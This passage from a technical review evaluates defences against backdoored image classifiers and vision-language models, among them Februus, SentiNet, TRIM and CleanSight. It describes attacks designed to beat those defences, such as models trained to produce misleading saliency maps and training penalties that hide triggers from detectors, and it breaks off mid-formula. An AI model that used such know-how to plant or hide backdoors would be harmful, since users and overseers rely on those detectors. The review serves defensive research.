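Yet removal could stop this attack without finding anything. Ma and colleagues give the example of an image with 1,000 pixels and $\beta=900$. Suppose that all 1,000 values are even and that a defence repaints a share $r$ of them. About half the repainted values will be odd, so

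$$N\approx1000-500r$$

The count drops below 900 once $r$ exceeds 0.2. A defence that repainted any quarter of the picture would leave about 875 even values and switch off the backdoor, even if its saliency map had peaked on a harmless object.

The attacker could lower $\beta$ to 600, and a defence would then have to repaint 80% of the image. But pure black and pure white both give even values (0 and 10,000), so a low $\beta$ could set off the backdoor on clean pictures with large black or white areas. How well removal works therefore depends on $\beta$, which a defender cannot learn from any heatmap.

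All four papers count a normal or scattered map as a success against saliency-based defences, and none reports an attack success rate after removal. The defence would probably fail in Li's case, would work by accident in Ma's example, and could either work or fail in the other two. Convincing evidence of evasion must include the attack success rate and restored accuracy after repair, at several thresholds, and a comparison with random masks of the same size to show whether the map contributed anything.

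### Small triggers in visual prompts

A saliency-based defence measurably failed against triggers that were small and localized. The setting was unusual. A visual prompt is a pattern of pixels, often a frame around the picture, that adapts a finished model to a new task without changing its weights. A customer can pay a provider to compute one. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, showed that the provider can plant a backdoor in the frame, so that a clean model misclassifies any image that carries the trigger. (This is not the group behind Cognitive Distillation.)

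The experiment used a frame 30 pixels wide on images of 224 by 224 pixels. A fixed black-and-white trigger in the corner worked almost every time, but it became less effective further from the frame. With a ResNet-50, the attack success rate dropped from 84.08% to 17.76% as the gap between trigger and frame grew from 26 to 54 pixels. Attacking from the centre of the image required computing the trigger's pixels together with the frame. The resulting trigger covered 4 by 4 pixels of the original CIFAR-10 image, or 1.6% of its area.

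Huang and colleagues ran SentiNet and STRIP on at least 1,000 triggered images for each of four models. The table shows the share of these images that each detector missed.

| Model | Attack success, computed trigger | SentiNet, fixed trigger | SentiNet, computed trigger | STRIP, computed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.6% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 87.2% |
| Big Transfer | 96.4% | 8.3% | 63.8% | 5.0% |
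| ResNeXt trained on Instagram photos | 93.0% | 1.0% | 74.4% | 7.8% |
| CLIP | 99.9% | 35.2% | 99.7% | 3.3% |

The most extreme result was on CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions. SentiNet flagged only 0.3% of the triggered images but 6.5% of the clean ones.

Huang and colleagues suggest that attackers can evade both detectors by making the trigger weaker. That may hold for ResNet-50, but the 37.1% figure for that model needs a caveat. About 38% of triggered images did not fool the model, and if the test included them, they may account for most of what SentiNet missed. A weak trigger cannot explain the results in the other three rows, where the trigger nearly always worked. STRIP caught at least 92% of those same attacks, so the trigger still controlled the prediction when STRIP blended other images over it. A region containing such a trigger should have passed the transplant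 test easily. The most likely fault is that SentiNet cut out the wrong region.

Huang and colleagues found that in every fixed-trigger attack SentiNet missed, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the trigger accurately. A mask drawn from the same map would leave the trigger in the image, so Februus would probably fail too, though they did not test it. The cause of the inaccurate maps is less clear, because the computed triggers differed from the fixed ones in three ways at once. They were larger, had a different pattern and sat in the centre instead of the corner. The model's weights are also clean, so it may have no features specific to the trigger for Grad-CAM to highlight.

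The only input-cleaning defence they tested passes the whole image through a denoising network. It cut the success rate of the computed triggers to about 6% on ResNet-50 and below 1% on the next two models, but on CLIP 53.4% of attacks still succeeded. Clean accuracy fell to between 16% and 43%, on a task where guessing scores 10%.

CLIP users can avoid the backdoor much more simply by deleting the visual prompt. The model already handles this task well from the class names alone, and its clean accuracy stayed about the same without the prompt. When a clean prompt replaced the backdoored one, the computed triggers reached the target class about 10% of the time, which is no better than chance.

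## Testing against attackers who target the saliency map

The triggers computed for a visual prompt on CLIP evaded Grad-CAM, although they weren't designed to. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, knows how the defence works and sets out to defeat it. Chou and colleagues point out that many earlier defences of neural networks gave little protection against such attackers. They therefore tried to break their own method, as did the Februus and Cognitive Distillation teams.

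### What the attacker controls

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, sorts attacks on saliency maps and similar explanations by whether they change the data, the model or the explanation. A backdoor attack generally changes both the data and the model. For a removal defence, it helps to distinguish attackers who can alter every pixel of an incoming image from those who can alter only the trigger and those who train the model.

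The attacker's control of the training matters most. Doan and colleagues assume that the attacker has this control, and Grad-CAM computes its map from the gradients of the model the attacker delivers. The attacker therefore shapes the map as well as choosing the trigger. Grad-CAM's good result in the randomisation tests doesn't protect the defender, because the map depends on weights that the attacker trained. The defender can't take the map from a trusted model instead, because a model without the backdoor hasn't learned to respond to the sticker.

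### Noise over the whole image

Chou and colleagues' tests showed that an attacker who can alter every pixel can make the heatmap highlight almost any region. They excluded this attack because their threat model covers only small objects placed in a scene. That is reasonable for road signs, but less so for a service that accepts uploaded files.

In Doan and colleagues' version, noise strong enough to mislead Grad-CAM also disabled the trigger. They show this on example images but give no rates. Their attack was also weak, because they computed the noise only to move the map and then scaled it up, without trying to keep the trigger working. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* describes attacks that controlled both the map and the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues changed the map to a chosen one while keeping the prediction nearly the same, and Zhang and colleagues changed the prediction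 while roughly keeping the original map. These attacks involved no backdoor trigger, but they make it doubtful that noise that misleads a map must also disable a trigger.

### Changing only the trigger

When Chou and colleagues confined the noise to a patch, the heatmap stayed near the patch. They also tried to make the heatmap as small as possible by adding noise inside a working patch until Grad-CAM no longer highlighted it. This succeeded, but the patch fooled the model less often as they added more noise.

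A fairer test optimises the patch from the start both to fool the model and to stay out of the saliency map. Chou and colleagues tried a range of weightings between these two goals. For each weighting they made 40 patches and put each one on 100 ImageNet photographs, giving 4,000 images. They counted a patch as hidden if its overlap with the Grad-CAM region was below 0.5. The weightings that fooled the model most often hid the patch least often, and at the best compromise about 10% of attempts fooled the model with a hidden patch. For comparison, the ordinary patch in their main experiment fooled a VGG-16 on 84.5% of images.

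This is the most careful adaptive experiment in the SentiNet paper, and it supports the view that hiding a patch is costly. It is weaker evidence about removing backdoor triggers, for several reasons:

- The model was an ordinary ImageNet classifier without a backdoor, so the attacker had no influence on its gradients.
- The 10% is an average over patches, whereas an attacker would use the best one. Chou and colleagues say the patches varied only slightly, but they do not give the best result.
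- The overlap limit suits detection better than removal. If it refers to the share of the patch that the map covers, a patch with 60% coverage counts as found, yet cutting out that 60% leaves the rest in the image.
- Februus's higher thresholds give smaller masks than SentiNet's, and a patch could escape them more easily.

Doan and colleagues cite SentiNet's result rather than repeating the experiment on a backdoored model. They call the attack infeasible in one place and, more accurately, an open challenge in another.

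Chou and colleagues discuss three more attacks without running them. In the first, part of the patch would resemble some other class, so that mask subtraction deletes that part and weakens the transplant test. They think such a patch would be very hard to build, and SentiNet's habit of also testing the untrimmed mask should help. In the second, the attacker would trick selective search into producing many tiny segments, so that the model recognises no other class and the mask stays too large. After inspecting the algorithm, they judge that an attacker who controls one small region probably cannot do this. The paper then sums up both as findings of an evaluation, although it reports no experiment on either. (Neither attack would matter to Februus, which has no class proposals to disturb.)

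Only the third of their attacks involves altering the model. An attacker who controls the training could teach the model to respond to SentiNet's inert pattern, which would spoil the comparison between the suspected region and a harmless filling. Chou and colleagues answer that the defender can choose the pattern after receiving the model. They add that random noise and a checkerboard gave nearly the same results on the trojaned face recogniser. But nobody had trained that model to react to either pattern, so the similar results don't show how well SentiNet would withstand this attack.

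The SentiNet paper reports that a partly transparent patch covering more than 35% of the image fell below the detection boundary while still fooling the model about 90% of the time. The attack defeats the transplant test rather than the saliency map, because SentiNet cannot distinguish a region that large from a large harmless object.

### Training penalties against Februus

Doan and colleagues tested an attacker who interferes with training. They trained backdoored models on Belgian traffic signs with an added penalty on the Grad-CAM saliency of triggered images. They report that with a weak penalty, the map still highlighted the trigger and removal worked as before. With a strong penalty, the attack success rate and the model's accuracy both fell, and its average confidence in its predictions dropped below 20%.

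They interpret this as a consequence of hiding the trigger. Some of it may instead come from the penalty they chose, which acted on the total saliency and not on its position. The Belgian sign model is a ResNet-18, and in the standard version of that design, the cells of the map before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant. If training drives the finished map to zero everywhere, no cell was positive before the ReLU, and the class score cannot exceed that constant. Limiting the predicted class's score in this way tends to make the model less confident or make it ignore the trigger. Reducing the total also does little to hide the trigger from Februus, because after rescaling, a fainter map of the same shape gives the same mask.

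Doan and colleagues mention two other penalties, one that pushed the map away from the trigger and one that made it random. Both are much closer to what an attacker would want, but Doan and colleagues report only that the trends were similar and give no figures.

The attack can still succeed despite the low confidence. With 62 classes of Belgian sign, a class with a probability of 20% will usually still rank first, and Februus passes on the predicted label without checking its probability. Doan and colleagues suggest that unusually low confidence could expose an attacker who trains the model this way. A buyer who checked the probabilities on delivery might well notice it, but the defence as tested does not include such a check.

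In their discussion of limitations, Doan and colleagues accept that adaptive training may let a trigger evade removal, though the attack would then succeed less often or show further signs that reveal it. This is more cautious than their claim that the method is robust against complex adaptive attacks.

### Adaptive attacks on Cognitive Distillation

Cognitive Distillation flags an image when an unusually small part of it is enough to produce the model's output, so an attacker might try to enlarge that part. Huang and colleagues, who designed the method, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Bigger patches and more opaque overlays lowered the detection rate, but a patch had to be about as large as the main object to escape detection.

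They also weakened the attacks by poisoning fewer training images or making the trigger fainter. Cognitive Distillation held up better than the rival detectors when fewer images were poisoned. It did worse than its rivals against an overlay blended in at less than 2%, though attacks this weak often fail anyway.

In the most demanding test, Huang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that encouraged backdoored models to respond evenly to all the pixels of a triggered image. This goes beyond their paper's threat model. The results varied with the type of trigger. In the table, the figures for ordinary training come from the same network and dataset, with AUROC measured on training images.

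| Type of trigger | Ordinary training: attack success | Ordinary training: AUROC | With the extra training term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, scattered pixels and an overlay (five attacks) | 98.4% to 100% | 99.9% to 100% | AUROC above 80%; the BadNets patch still succeeded 100% of the time |
| Changes of style, such as a photo filter (three attacks) | 95.2% to 100% | 97.8% to 98.9% | Masks grew larger; attack success at most 40%, and 15.6% for the Nashville filter |
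| Optimised noise, a repeating signal and a warp (three attacks) | 98.4% to 99.8% | 95.7% to 100% | Still detectable; attack success low |

For style triggers, the attacker faced a real trade-off. The masks became large enough to look normal, but most of the attacks stopped working.

The first row is harder to interpret. The extra term did not weaken the BadNets patch. Huang and colleagues conclude that it did not help the attacker either, because the detector still worked. However, "above 80%" could describe anything from an almost perfect detector to one that ranks a clean image as more suspicious than a triggered one in nearly a fifth of comparisons. STRIP averaged 78.6% on training images in the paper's ordinary tests, which is not robust detection. The result for these triggers therefore depends on where in that range they fell.

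This test concerns the size of the mask and did not try to change its location, which an attacker who wanted to defeat removal would care about. A backdoored model that responds to every pixel of a sticker might even make removal easier, since the mask would then cover the whole sticker.

### Models trained to give misleading maps

Studies from the attacker's side have produced results much less favourable to the defender. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) altered three ImageNet classifiers to make their saliency maps misleading. Some of the altered models highlighted the edge of the picture regardless of what the picture showed. Others swapped the maps of two classes, so that the map for an elephant highlighted a fire engine. Top-1 accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, and top-5 accuracy by about 1.

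The effect held across the whole ImageNet validation set. It also carried over between methods, so that altering a model to mislead one kind of map misled others too. Comparing Grad-CAM with a second map is therefore a weak safeguard, at least when both come from signals passed backwards through the same network. (Heo and colleagues did not include occlusion, which uses only the outputs.)

These models had no backdoor trigger, and their maps were wrong on ordinary images. A person who looked at a few heatmaps would notice the problem, but the automatic calibration in Februus probably would not detect it. If the map always highlights the border, removing the highlighted region hardly affects accuracy, so the loss stays well within the defence's 2% limit.

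*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* combines the two ideas. Its models give normal predictions and maps on clean images, but the trigger changes the prediction and makes the map misleading. In one version of the attack, the map highlights an irrelevant part of the image, and in another it looks as if the trigger were not there. The paper reports that such attacks work against three families of explanation methods, including Grad-CAM's, and that a single model can have several triggers with different misleading maps. In a test on Android malware, the altered classifier labelled malicious apps as harmless and its explanations pointed to their harmless features.

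The paper concludes that the fully disguised version subverts backdoor detection based on explanations. The same researchers had found that Februus worked against an ordinary backdoor, so their conclusion does not rest on a defence they had failed to get working.

Removal fails in the running example if the stickered stop sign produces the map of a clean one, such as $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.4&0.1\end{pmatrix}$. At a threshold of 0.7, the defence cuts out the top left quarter, which shows part of the sign, and leaves the sticker in the bottom right. The model still classifies the image as "speed limit". This outcome would not alert the defender, because most clean images also keep their prediction after a repair. Calibration would not help either, since the maps of clean images are normal.

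*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence against such backdoors. The defence draws on batch normalisation, in which the network rescales its internal values using averages stored during training. The paper describes several of the attacks as fine-tuning that only slightly adjusts a model, which suggests that anyone who supplies trained models could carry them out.

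### Whether a hidden trigger has to be weaker

Chou and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM captures some inherent saliency of a patch, which an attacker cannot reduce without weakening the attack. Doan and colleagues describe hiding the trigger and keeping the model accurate as contradictory objectives. If this were true in general, any trigger strong enough to be dangerous would show up on the map, which would protect saliency-based removal from such attackers.

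The argument is sound if nobody has altered the model to distort its saliency map. An attacker who can redesign a sticker but not change the model's weights has little room to hide the sticker from the map while keeping its effect.

It fails when the attacker also chooses the weights. In a ResNet, the cells of the map must add up to the class score, but the sum does not determine which cells are large. Take the weighted sum from the running example and exchange two of its cells:

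$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.4&0.8\\-0.2&2.0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0.8\\-0.2&-0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Both add up to 2.2, so they give "speed limit" the same score. The first peaks on the sticker and the second on the opposite corner. In an honestly trained network, a cell usually responds to the part of the image beneath it. But this isn't guaranteed, because each cell in the last layer of a deep network receives information from a wide area of the image.

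The measurements agree with this. Heo and colleagues changed the saliency maps of entire networks while losing about 2 points of accuracy, and *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* changed predictions and maps together. The computed triggers on CLIP show that a strong trigger can escape detection even when the model is clean.

Hiding the trigger from the saliency map did weaken the attack for the patches of Chou and colleagues, the style triggers of Huang and colleagues and the penalised models of Doan and colleagues. The first result is good evidence about patches on a model that was not trained to hide its trigger. The other two show that particular ways of training a model to hide its trigger weaken the attack, but other ways may weaken it less. A defender should therefore not assume that hiding the trigger will weaken the attack when the model comes from someone they do not trust,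 which is the situation removal defences are meant for.

### What a defence's own tests can show

A test of this kind can only understate the danger. If $S$ is the set of attacks that the researchers tried and $R(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ with the defence running, then

$$\max_{a\in S}R(a)\le\max_aR(a)$$

where the right-hand side covers every attack available to the attacker. A successful attack proves that the defence can fail. An unsuccessful one shows only that this attempt did not work, and how much that is worth depends on how hard the researchers tried. People who have just designed a defence know it well, which helps, but they have little reason to spend months on breaking it.

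The defences' own papers also omit the most relevant number, the attack success rate after repair. The tests of SentiNet and Cognitive Distillation cover only detection. Doan and colleagues measured removal in most of their experiments, but for the models trained with a penalty they report accuracy, attack success and confidence, not the attack success rate after repair.

That gap makes their result hard to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong penalty moves the map off the trigger but lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 60%. If Februus then removes nothing useful, the weakened attack still succeeds 60% of the time after the repair, compared with 0.12% for the ordinary backdoor on the same signs.

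### Criteria for a credible test

An adaptive test of a removal defence should meet the following conditions.

1. The attacker controls everything that the threat model allows. For most removal defences this includes the weights, so a test on an honest model with a redesigned patch is not enough. Published attacks that already mislead saliency maps are the natural starting point.
2. The researchers first show that the attack does what it is meant to do, by measuring how much of the trigger the mask covers with and without it. If the map has hardly moved, as with Doan and colleagues' weak penalty, the defence has not faced a real test.
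3. The main result is the attack success rate after removal and inpainting, together with restored accuracy and clean accuracy. The defender recalibrates the threshold for each attacked model, as in real use. Random masks of the same size show whether the map still contributes anything.
4. The results cover a range of attack strengths and not just a weak and a strong setting. An attacker will look for the point in between where the backdoor still works and the map no longer finds it.
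5. The researchers report the best attack as well as the average. They should choose it on one set of images and measure it on another. With 100 images per patch and a true success rate of 10%, the measured rate typically varies by about 3 points by chance, so the best of 40 patches will look better than it is.
6. Any sign that supposedly gives the attack away becomes part of the defence. If low confidence is to count as protection, the defender needs a confidence limit and a false alarm rate for it, and the attacker gets to know the limit.
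7. Someone other than the designers repeats the test, on more than one network and dataset. Doan and colleagues' penalty results come from a single dataset and Huang and colleagues' from a single network, while Grad-CAM's ability to find even ordinary triggers differs greatly between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

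## Working without gradients, and on vision-language and text models

An attacker who trains the model can distort its gradients, and a customer who buys predictions through an online service never gets the gradients. A defence that relies only on the model's outputs avoids both problems. The simplest such defence is occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time. An image has too many possible regions to try them all, so the newer methods differ mainly in how they choose what to cover.

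### Removing one region at a time

*Beyond Small Patches* proposes a defence called TRIM (Trigger Removal by Identifying Manipulated Regions). TRIM gets its candidate regions from the Segment Anything Model, a public network that outlines objects and their parts.

1. The segmentation model divides the image into regions. TRIM drops the tiny ones and merges those that overlap heavily.
2. TRIM sets aside any region larger than a quarter of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
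3. It inpaints one of the remaining regions, leaves the rest of the image alone and asks the protected model to classify the result. It does this for each region in turn.
4. It flags the regions whose removal changed the prediction, joins them into one mask and inpaints the original image once over that mask.

In one example from the paper, a sticker makes the model classify a stop sign as "turn left". Removing the letters of "STOP" one at a time, or parts of the pole, does not change the prediction, but removing the sticker changes it back to "stop".

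TRIM also remembers the regions it has already tested. A separate network turns each region into a list of numbers $z$, and TRIM compares a new region $i$ with a remembered one $j$ by

$$\kappa(z_i,z_j)=\exp(-\gamma\|z_i-z_j\|^2)$$

which is 1 for identical regions and close to 0 for very different ones. Above 0.9, TRIM reuses the earlier verdict. After 1,000 images, it had to inpaint only 10.2% of the regions on CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

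TRIM's memory can also preserve mistakes. If removing the "8" from one 80 km/h sign changes the prediction, TRIM stores the digit as a trigger and may cut it out of later signs without running the model again to check. This could explain why, in one set of tests, lowering the matching threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%.

The table gives the main results. Each cell shows the figure without the defence, then with it.

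| Data and attack | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of five attacks | 97.94% / 3.77% | 91.89% / 85.83% | Not given |
| ImageNet-10, average of five attacks | 78.45% / 5.06% | 81.58% / 76.81% | Not given |
| CIFAR-10, two triggers | 91.56% / 3.45% | 89.73% / 84.13% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger in pieces | 88.21% / 2.03% | 86.45% / 84.56% | 2.92% |
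| CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran's sample-specific trigger | 98.12% / 16.34% | 90.56% / 86.03% | 5.06% |

The ImageNet-10 average includes an attack that succeeded 10.46% of the time before any defence, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With that attack excluded, TRIM reduced the average success rate from 95.5% to 4.8%.

A false alarm does more harm in TRIM than in SentiNet, which may flag a clean image that the model would still classify correctly after a repair. Apart from matches in its memory, TRIM flags a clean image only if removing a region changed the prediction, so most false alarms on correctly classified images are also new errors. In the sample-specific test, TRIM flagged 5.06% of clean images and clean accuracy fell by 4.53 points. In the two-trigger test, it flagged 5.16% but accuracy fell by 5.60 points. TRIM does not alter images it doesn't flag, so these two figures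 probably come from different runs. Visible damage affected fewer clean images, about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% to 1.6% on ImageNet-10 near the default settings.

One of the five attacks is named "Blended", but its trigger was probably a small patch rather than an overlay, so TRIM's success against it is not evidence that TRIM works on spread triggers. The paper never describes an overlay, and the caption of the main results gives the trigger size as 3 by 3 pixels. (That size seems wrong for ImageNet-10, because a 9-pixel trigger would be below the paper's 32-pixel minimum for a region.) TRIM could also hardly have removed an overlay by repairing a few regions, yet the success rate of "Blended" fell to about 6% on both datasets.

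Two complete triggers with the same target should defeat the method, because removing either one leaves the other to produce the same prediction. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem. Its low rate of 3.45% with two triggers may come from an easier case, since the two triggers in its illustrated example have different targets. Removing the stronger one then changes the answer, and TRIM flags it.

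*Beyond Small Patches* reports no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the method could try two copies of a sticker, a sticker larger than a quarter of the image, or one too faint for the segmentation model to outline.

Each diffusion repair takes 5.87 seconds, so testing 50 regions would take about five minutes. A defender could instead use interpolation and a smaller segmentation model. Inpainting and classifying 50 regions one after another would then take about 3 seconds, based on the published times for each step.

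TRIM thus removes the need for gradients and for clean images. The trigger must still be localized and must still dominate the prediction.

### Scoring patches with a masked autoencoder

Sun and colleagues' masked-autoencoder defence also needs only the predicted label. It scores the patches of a fixed grid, so it doesn't depend on outlines. Each patch's trigger score is the average of two other scores.

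For the first score, the autoencoder hides three quarters of the patches at random and restores them, and repeats this until it has restored every patch at least once. The defence then compares the original with the restored image using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look locally. A sticker is hard to predict from the rest of a stop sign, so its patch differs from the restoration and scores high.

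The second score uses the label. Over $N$ restorations, the score of patch $p$ is

$$S_p=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}m_{n,p}\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_n\neq\hat y]$$

where $m_{n,p}$ is 1 if restoration $n$ hid the patch, $\hat y_n$ is the label after that restoration and $\hat y$ is the original label. Suppose that the sticker fits in one patch and that the label changes exactly when the mask hides it. The sticker's patch then scores about 0.75. A harmless patch is also hidden in three quarters of those restorations, so it scores about 0.56, which is uncomfortably close.

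To widen the gap, the defence hides a connected group of high-scoring patches and checks the label again. If the label changes, it raises that group's scores and lowers those of the other candidates; if not, it does the reverse. Ten rounds were enough for the triggers Sun and colleagues tried.

Their tests include Nguyen and Tran's sample-specific trigger, and they ran Februus on it as well.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success rate / restored accuracy | German traffic signs: attack success rate |
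|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% / 1.6% | 98.7% |
| Februus with XGrad-CAM | 68.1% / 29.9% | 24.8% |
| Februus with Grad-CAM++ | 35.9% / 55.8% | 12.2% |
| Masked autoencoder, smaller version | 10.5% / 81.8% | 21.4% |
| Masked autoencoder, larger version | 13.0% / 80.0% | 27.4% |

Removal can still partly work when the heatmap is scattered. These triggers are coloured curves and shapes, often in several fragments. In one example, the repair removed a red line but left a blue one, and the model still predicted the right label. On traffic signs, Februus with Grad-CAM++ had a lower attack success rate than the masked autoencoder.

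Sun and colleagues' method barely lowers accuracy on small clean images but lowers it by more than 11 points on ImageNet, despite their claim that it doesn't compromise clean images. With the larger autoencoder, clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.5% to 98.4% on traffic signs, but from 84.0% to 72.6% on 50 ImageNet classes and from 82.3% to 69.5% on 100. On the 100 classes, the model did better on repaired triggered images (73.9%) than on clean ones, as it did with Februus on road signs. The reason is probably similar: when there is no sticker, the label changes mainly when the mask hides the object itself.

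This method relaxes the same conditions as TRIM and also does not need a region with clear edges. Sun and colleagues restrict it to local triggers. Their "Blended" trigger is a faint patch of noise in the lower right corner, so the attack of that name is not an overlay in either paper.

### Purifying the whole image

ZIP and SampDetox do not need the model's gradients, and they do not require a localized trigger because they change every image as a whole. ZIP first applies a simple transformation, such as blurring the image or removing its colour, to damage any trigger, then uses a diffusion model to redraw the lost detail. SampDetox adds a little noise everywhere to weaken faint triggers, uses structural similarity to find visible ones, and adds much heavier noise around them before a diffusion model cleans the image.

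The figures below come from papers that proposed competing defences, whose researchers had more reason to tune their own methods. In *Beyond Small Patches*, ZIP left an average attack success rate of 35.2% on CIFAR-10, but the results ranged from 3.6% to 88.2% depending on the attack. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, tested both methods on four backdoored image encoders with a classifier attached. ZIP left between 16% and 55% of attacks working and SampDetox between 11% and 47%. Clean accuracy fell by 12 to 17 points with ZIP and by 9 to 16 with SampDetox. (This group is not the one behind Cognitive Distillation or the visual-prompt attack.)

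Whole-image repair succeeded against a warp trigger, which cutting out a region can't remove. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, tested several defences on a model that answers questions about images and captions them. ZIP lowered the warp trigger's success rate from at least 98% to between 2% and 7% on four datasets. Blurring alone left it at about 99%, so the redrawing probably causes most of the drop, perhaps by straightening the bent edges. When the trigger was an overlay of a cartoon cat, between 65% and 99% of attacks still worked after ZIP.

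In the same tests, Sun and colleagues' masked autoencoder left 96% to 100% of the overlay attacks working, and 27% to 88% of the attacks with an ordinary patch. The patch results understate how well the method works, because Zhang and colleagues used only the score based on how the image looks. Their model writes sentences, so it has no fixed class label to check.

### Cutting attention in vision-language models

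In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into visual tokens, a small network called an adapter converts them into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer based on the picture and the accompanying text. A defender can clean the picture before it reaches the model. *Beyond Small Patches* shows TRIM removing handwritten labels that mislead these models, such as "bicycle" on a hat, but only in example pictures.

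Zhang and colleagues' defence, CleanSight, works inside the model, blocking the visual tokens that carry the trigger rather than changing the pixels. They planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, by training its adapter on 3,000 examples, half of them with a trigger in the image and a fixed phrase in the answer. In the middle layers of such a model, text usually receives much more attention than the image. On triggered inputs this reversed, and the extra attention went to the visual tokens where the trigger was.

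CleanSight measures this shift separately in each attention head. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, it divides the attention that the latest token gives to the image by the attention it gives to the user's text:

$$S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_j}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_j}$$

It puts the ratios from three consecutive layers into one list $s$ and compares them with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each ratio on 200 clean examples:

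$$d(s)=\left\|\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right\|_2$$

Suppose there are only two heads, with clean average ratios of 0.4 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.1. An input with ratios of 0.9 and 0.8 is 5 and 3 standard deviations above those averages, so $d=\sqrt{25+9}\approx5.8$. CleanSight flags an input if its $d$ exceeds the 99th percentile for the clean examples. It then blocks any visual token that receives more than 0.0001 of at least one head's attention, so the later layers don't use that token for the rest of the answer.

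The table shows the results on two sets of questions about images. Without the defence, every attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time. The clean score measures agreement with human answers on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Trigger | VQAv2: attack success with CleanSight | VQAv2: clean score without / with | OK-VQA: attack success with CleanSight | OK-VQA: clean score without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
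| Patch | 0% | 62.9 / 62.6 | 0% | 61.1 / 56.9 |
| Overlay | 0% | 67.1 / 68.4 | 2.7% | 57.6 / 57.8 |
| Steganographic noise | 0% | 65.5 / 63.0 | 0% | 57.6 / 57.9 |
| Warp | 0% | 68.1 / 68.1 | 0% | 62.0 / 55.9 |
| TrojVLM (patch, phrase hidden in a normal answer) | 3.1% | 68.4 / 65.5 | 4.7% | 52.7 / 48.7 |
| VLOOD (patch, trained on outside data) | 0% | 53.7 / 65.0 | 0% | 66.5 / 53.3 |

These results on spread triggers are far better than those of any pixel-based defence in the same tests. On four sizes of the newer Qwen3-VL, CleanSight also reduced the success rate of the patch, overlay and noise attacks from 100% to 0%, and the clean score fell by at most 2.6 points. Nearly all the undefended success rates for LLaVA are multiples of 1/256, which suggests test sets of 256 images. A 0% result on 256 images is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%.

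With CleanSight, the score on clean inputs falls by 13.3 points in the worst test, although Zhang and colleagues call the clean scores almost identical to the undefended ones. If both scores in that test come from the same questions, CleanSight must have altered at least 13% of the clean inputs, whereas its threshold should flag about 1%.

It is also unclear how selective the pruning is. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 visual tokens, and a head that spread 6% of its attention evenly over them would put every token above the limit of 0.0001. When Zhang and colleagues pruned every input without testing it first, the clean score fell by 9 to 14 points, so the pruning also removes useful content.

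After 90% of the visual tokens were removed at random, the patch and overlay attacks still succeeded every time, and the noise attack succeeded 98.8% of the time. The overlay result fits the calculation that a strong, spread-out trigger survives unless almost all of it is removed. But the pruning starts after the first 12 of the model's 32 layers, and by then the remaining tokens may carry information from the removed ones, so removing 90% of the tokens isn't equivalent to removing 90% of the pixels.

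Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoored models with penalties designed to evade CleanSight. Each cell gives the attack success rate without the defence, then with it.

| What the penalty encourages | Patch | Overlay | Steganographic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal ratio of image to text attention | 100% / 0% | 99.6% / 0% | 98.4% / 7.4% |
| A normal deviation score $d$ | 88.4% / 0% | 98.8% / 0% | 52.7% / 4.2% |
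| Even attention over the image | 89.4% / 0% | 97.6% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Unlike the Februus paper, the CleanSight paper reports attack success after the defence. It concludes that an attacker can't hide the shift in attention without destroying the backdoor. The 52.7% result supports this, but most of the other attacks stayed nearly as strong as before. CleanSight still detected 92% to 100% of the triggered inputs, so the penalties mostly failed to hide the shift. The tests use one model and one dataset, report no range of penalty strengths, and never combine a penalty against detection with the one against pruning.

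The attacker in these tests can change only the adapter or a similarly small set of added weights. Zhang and colleagues justify this limit on the grounds that a defender can compare the rest of the model with the official public copy. Someone who buys a complete model from an unknown supplier has no official copy to compare it with.

CleanSight works without gradients or inpainting, and the trigger does not have to be localized. It still needs clean examples and access to the model's internals, and the trigger must draw unusual attention.

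### Masking an image step by step

Many image systems use someone else's encoder and add only a small classifier or a language model. A defender checking such an encoder for a backdoor may have no training data and no fixed set of classes. BackdoorIDS, by Huang and colleagues, needs only the embedding, the list of numbers that the encoder outputs to summarise an image.

It divides the image into 16 by 16 patches and blanks them out one at a time in random order, up to three quarters of the image, computing an embedding at each step. The embedding of a clean image drifts gradually as content disappears. If the image contains a trigger, the embedding hardly moves at first, because the trigger dominates it, and then jumps once the mask has damaged enough of the trigger to disable it.

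To detect the jump, BackdoorIDS takes the average distance $\tilde P$ between the first five embeddings and sets a radius

$$r=s\tilde P$$

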